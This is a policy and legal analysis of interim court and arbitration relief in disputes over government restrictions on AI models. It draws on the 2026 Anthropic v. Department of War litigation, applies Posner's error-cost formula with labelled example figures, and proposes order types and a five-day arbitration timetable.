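In March and April 2026, American courts had to decide whether to suspend national security orders against the AI company Anthropic. Its contracts barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, and it refused to drop these limits. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government objected that Anthropic restricted Claude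 too much, so the judges did not have to weigh evidence like that in the Fable 5 dispute. The case is more useful for showing how fast courts act and whether agencies obey them.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9. Judge Rita Lin granted an injunction on March 26, 17 days later, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The injunction suspended the president's directive and one of the two designations. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) set Anthropic's bond at $100 and delayed the injunction's effect by seven days, which gave the government time to appeal. It required a compliance report by April 6 but left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

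Agencies seem to have obeyed the injunction. GSA, the federal government's main purchasing agency, restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. According to Mondaq's summary of the government's April 6 report, agencies withdrew their guidance against Anthropic and restored access. The Pentagon sent a memorandum to its senior leaders on April 2, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026). These are the government's own accounts, but the required report at least gave the judge specific claims to check.

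Only the federal appeals court in Washington could review the other designation, and Anthropic did worse there. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. They accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government even if it won. But they were unwilling to make the military keep an unwanted supplier "during an active military conflict". They expressed no view on who was likely to win, and they expedited the case, with all briefs due by May 13 and a hearing on May 19.

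The ruling still took until September 25. The Pentagon had ordered its staff on March 6 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), and that deadline passed 23 days before the ruling. The judges upheld the designation two to one. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

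Judge Lin had meanwhile struck down the first designation for good on August 27. Both cases continue. Anthropic asked the Washington court for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up the case.

Seventeen days is fast for an injunction, but with the seven-day delay, an injunction on that schedule would have taken effect six days after the Fable 5 shutdown ended. Judge Lin's injunction also could not stop the Pentagon from excluding Claude, because a second order under another law also excluded it. An interim order in an AI trade dispute would therefore have to be drafted to cover any replacement measure with the same effect.

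### Weighing the two possible mistakes

In 1986 Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote a formula for weighing a wrong order against a wrong refusal, in a dispute between a medical supplier and its distributor called *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*. Applied to an AI restriction, the judge should suspend it if

P × Hc > (1 − P) × Hs

P is the chance that the challenger will win the full case. Hc is the irreparable harm to the challenger if the restriction stays in the meantime. Hs is the harm to others if the judge lifts it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly keeping the restriction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly lifting it.

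The figures in this example are invented. A government has banned a foreign model, and the full case will take 90 days. If the model is hosted on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off again within minutes. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The chance of serious misuse is ten times higher for published weights because it covers years of use instead of 90 days.

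| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| P, chance that the challenger wins | 60% | 60% |
| Hc, harm if the ban stays | $40 million | $40 million |
| Chance of a serious misuse if the ban ends | 1% | 10% |
| Damage from that misuse | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Hs, expected harm to others | $20 million | $200 million |
| P × Hc | $24 million | $24 million |
| (1 − P) × Hs | $8 million | $80 million |
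| Result | Suspend the ban | Keep the ban |

The judge would suspend the ban on the hosted model if the challenger had more than a 33% chance of winning. For published weights, the chance would have to exceed 83%.

The danger of interim relief depends on whether the order itself would cause the irreversible step. If the weights of a banned model are already circulating, as DeepSeek's are, attackers have them whatever the judge decides. Lifting a ban on ordinary business use would then add much less danger than the right-hand column suggests.

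The formula handles rare disasters badly because its result can depend on a difference in probability that nobody could detect in five days, or perhaps at all. If the hosted model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, that adds $100 million to Hs, the right side rises to $48 million, and the ban stays. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the right side is only $12 million, and the judge should suspend the ban.

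Posner's formula is also a poor fit for safety measures because it discounts the harm to others by the chance that the challenger will win, and a developer with a dangerous model can still win because the government spared a domestic rival. A careful judge would therefore compare P × Hc with the full Hs. The hosted model would still pass, by $24 million to $20 million, but with little room for error.

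The harm to the challenger is no easier to estimate. In April the Washington judges described Anthropic's financial risk as "relatively contained". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that by September the company was estimating its lost business in the billions of dollars.

Still, the formula gives the judge something definite to ask for. It also shows why interim relief matters more at the WTO than in investment arbitration, where the prospect of damages reduces Hc.

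### Five kinds of order

Fully suspending the measure would put the model back on the market for everyone until the final ruling. This protects small customers as well as large ones and is easy to enforce, since the developer only has to turn the service back on. A government would object that one judge, after a few days, had overruled its security agencies. That objection is decisive against releasing unpublished weights. For a hosted model, the tribunal could require the developer to keep logs, report misuse within a day and shut the model down again if the judge withdrew the order. These conditions would reduce the danger, but a cyberattack can take only an hour, and they could not undo it.

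Access for named users under added safeguards carries less risk. A tribunal could reopen the model for government testers, hospitals or existing business customers whose identity the developer has checked. The Pentagon case is an argument against this, because the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid examining every contractor's use of Claude separately. But Commerce did distinguish between users in June. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* that it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on the fourteenth day of the shutdown.

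A list of users can favor big companies with good lawyers. The tribunal would need to publish its criteria and give others a quick way to apply. Otherwise, a firm like Legion LegalTech would remain without access while its larger competitors resumed work.

A tribunal could also leave the restriction in place but have it expire unless the government gives its reasons by a set date. The tribunal would not have to predict anything about the model. But officials might answer with boilerplate, or miss the date during a real emergency and lose a justified ban. To prevent these problems, the rules could list what the reasons must cover, such as the evidence, the milder options considered and the treatment of similar models, and allow one short extension. The deadline could be short, since according to Bot Mutiny, the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, 16 days after Hegseth's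 formal determination.

To back an interim order, the challenger might post security in case suspending the ban causes damage, or the government might owe compensation if the ban proves unlawful. No developer could post enough security to cover a possible catastrophe, and an amount large enough to matter would exclude start-ups. Security could reasonably cover smaller costs, such as monitoring and repairing systems after an incident. Compensation brings back the fear of regulatory chill, but a treaty could limit that by making the government pay only for days after it missed a deadline or disobeyed an order, so that an official who acted quickly and explained the decision would risk nothing.

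Under a freeze on retaliation, the complaining government would promise not to raise tariffs, cut off chip supplies or ban the other side's models while the emergency case runs. WTO rules already forbid unilateral retaliation, but several members have laws that allow it. The complainant would object that a freeze takes away its leverage while the ban continues to hurt its companies. To address this, the freeze would last at most 90 days and end immediately if the restricting government failed to hand over its reasons or ignored an order. A freeze alone would not help users, but it may keep a dispute over one model from spreading.

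For most disputes over hosted models, the best combination seems to be granting named access within days and letting the measure expire unless the government gives reasons within about three weeks. For unpublished weights, a tribunal could safely offer little more than a deadline for reasons and a fast final ruling. If the government missed that deadline, it should have to explain itself before a judge, and the weights should stay unpublished until then.

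### The June order on a five-day timetable

An emergency ruling would have had to come early in the second week of an 18-day shutdown to be of much use. A commercial case described by Lowther and Hummelmose provides a realistic schedule. Polish contractors wanted to stop a Swedish buyer from calling in a guarantee. The emergency arbitrator received the file the day after the application and the buyer's answer a day later. On the third day after the referral, the contractors replied and the arbitrator held a video hearing. The arbitrator issued the award on the fifth day.

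The table applies that schedule to the June order. Britain is the imagined complainant because its AI Security Institute lost access partway through an evaluation. The 90 days for the full decision run from the application.

| Date | Imagined case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fri., June 12 | Britain's lawyers start work | Commerce sends its letter and Anthropic disables both models |
| Sat., June 13 | Britain applies for emergency relief | Both models are offline |
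| Sun., June 14 | The emergency arbitrator receives the file and sets a timetable | |
| Mon., June 15 | Commerce answers and submits its evidence in confidence | |
| Wed., June 17 | Britain replies and the arbitrator holds a closed hearing | |
| Fri., June 19 | Emergency ruling | |
| Tue., June 23 | Three arbitrators from a standing list take over | Legion sues in Washington |
| Fri., June 26 | The arbitrators send technical questions to an independent evaluator | Commerce approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
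| Tue., June 30 | The parties report a settlement | Commerce lifts the controls |
| Wed., July 1 | | Fable 5 returns |
| Fri., July 3 | The order would have expired without full reasons | |
| Fri., Sept. 11 | Final decision, if Britain still wants one | |

The emergency ruling would have come four days before Legion went to court and 11 days before the controls ended. It is harder to guess what the arbitrator would have ordered. Amazon's bypass was real, and Anthropic did not publish its comparison with weaker models until June 30, so the arbitrator would have had little beyond Anthropic's word that the bypass added nothing new. Ordering general access for foreigners on that evidence would have been bold, especially before the new classifier was ready.

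Access for the British institute would have been much easier to justify, because its staff work for an allied government and their job is to test dangerous abilities. Anthropic could also have easily checked a few hundred names, though not the nationality of every user. Canadian developers would have had to wait for a second round of applications or for the settlement.

Interim relief would have given a small group at least 11 days of access and produced a written account of the government's evidence by the first Monday. The account might have mattered more, because it is easier to settle quickly when both sides know what they are arguing about.

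If Commerce had kept the controls, the September 11 decision would have come 94 days after Fable 5's release and 59 days before Fable 5.2's, which is late but still within the model's life. After the actual settlement, the tribunal would have had no ban to lift. The treaty could still let the tribunal rule when a government has reserved the right to act again, as Commerce did, and the ruling would then apply to the next letter.

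### The consent it would need

The United States would have to agree to all this in advance, because a government that has just issued an emergency order has no reason to set up a tribunal to review it. The United States would also have to accept outside review of export controls based on security, which contradicts its position at the WTO. The Commerce Department would have to show classified or commercially secret material to an arbitrator, so the two governments would need a list of arbitrators with security clearance before any dispute began.

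Congress would probably have to pass a law telling Commerce to carry out emergency orders, because a promise to obey them would not be enough by itself. In March 1999, within about a day of Germany's request, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to do all it could to stop the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him the same day. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a different ICJ judgment was not enforceable in American courts without legislation.

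An interim order could be simple to carry out. The June letter imposed a license requirement, so Commerce could have obeyed an order covering named users by granting them licenses, without withdrawing the letter or admitting a mistake.

Britain would have to accept the same rules for its own restrictions, including any future ban on an American model. Anthropic would have to give an independent evaluator access to the models, and could promise this by contract. The two governments could use Article 25 arbitration, as MPIA members do for appeals, without the other WTO members' permission. They would need a separate agreement for services or security questions that WTO law does not cover.

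Allies might start with a narrower agreement that no emergency order will cut off each other's official testers from a model for more than five days without written reasons, and that an arbitrator can restore their access. The American government would give up little, because it already shares models with selected partners, and it would gain the same protection for its own testers when another country restricts a model. Agreeing on a power to reopen a model to the public would be far harder, and looks unachievable between the United States and China for now.
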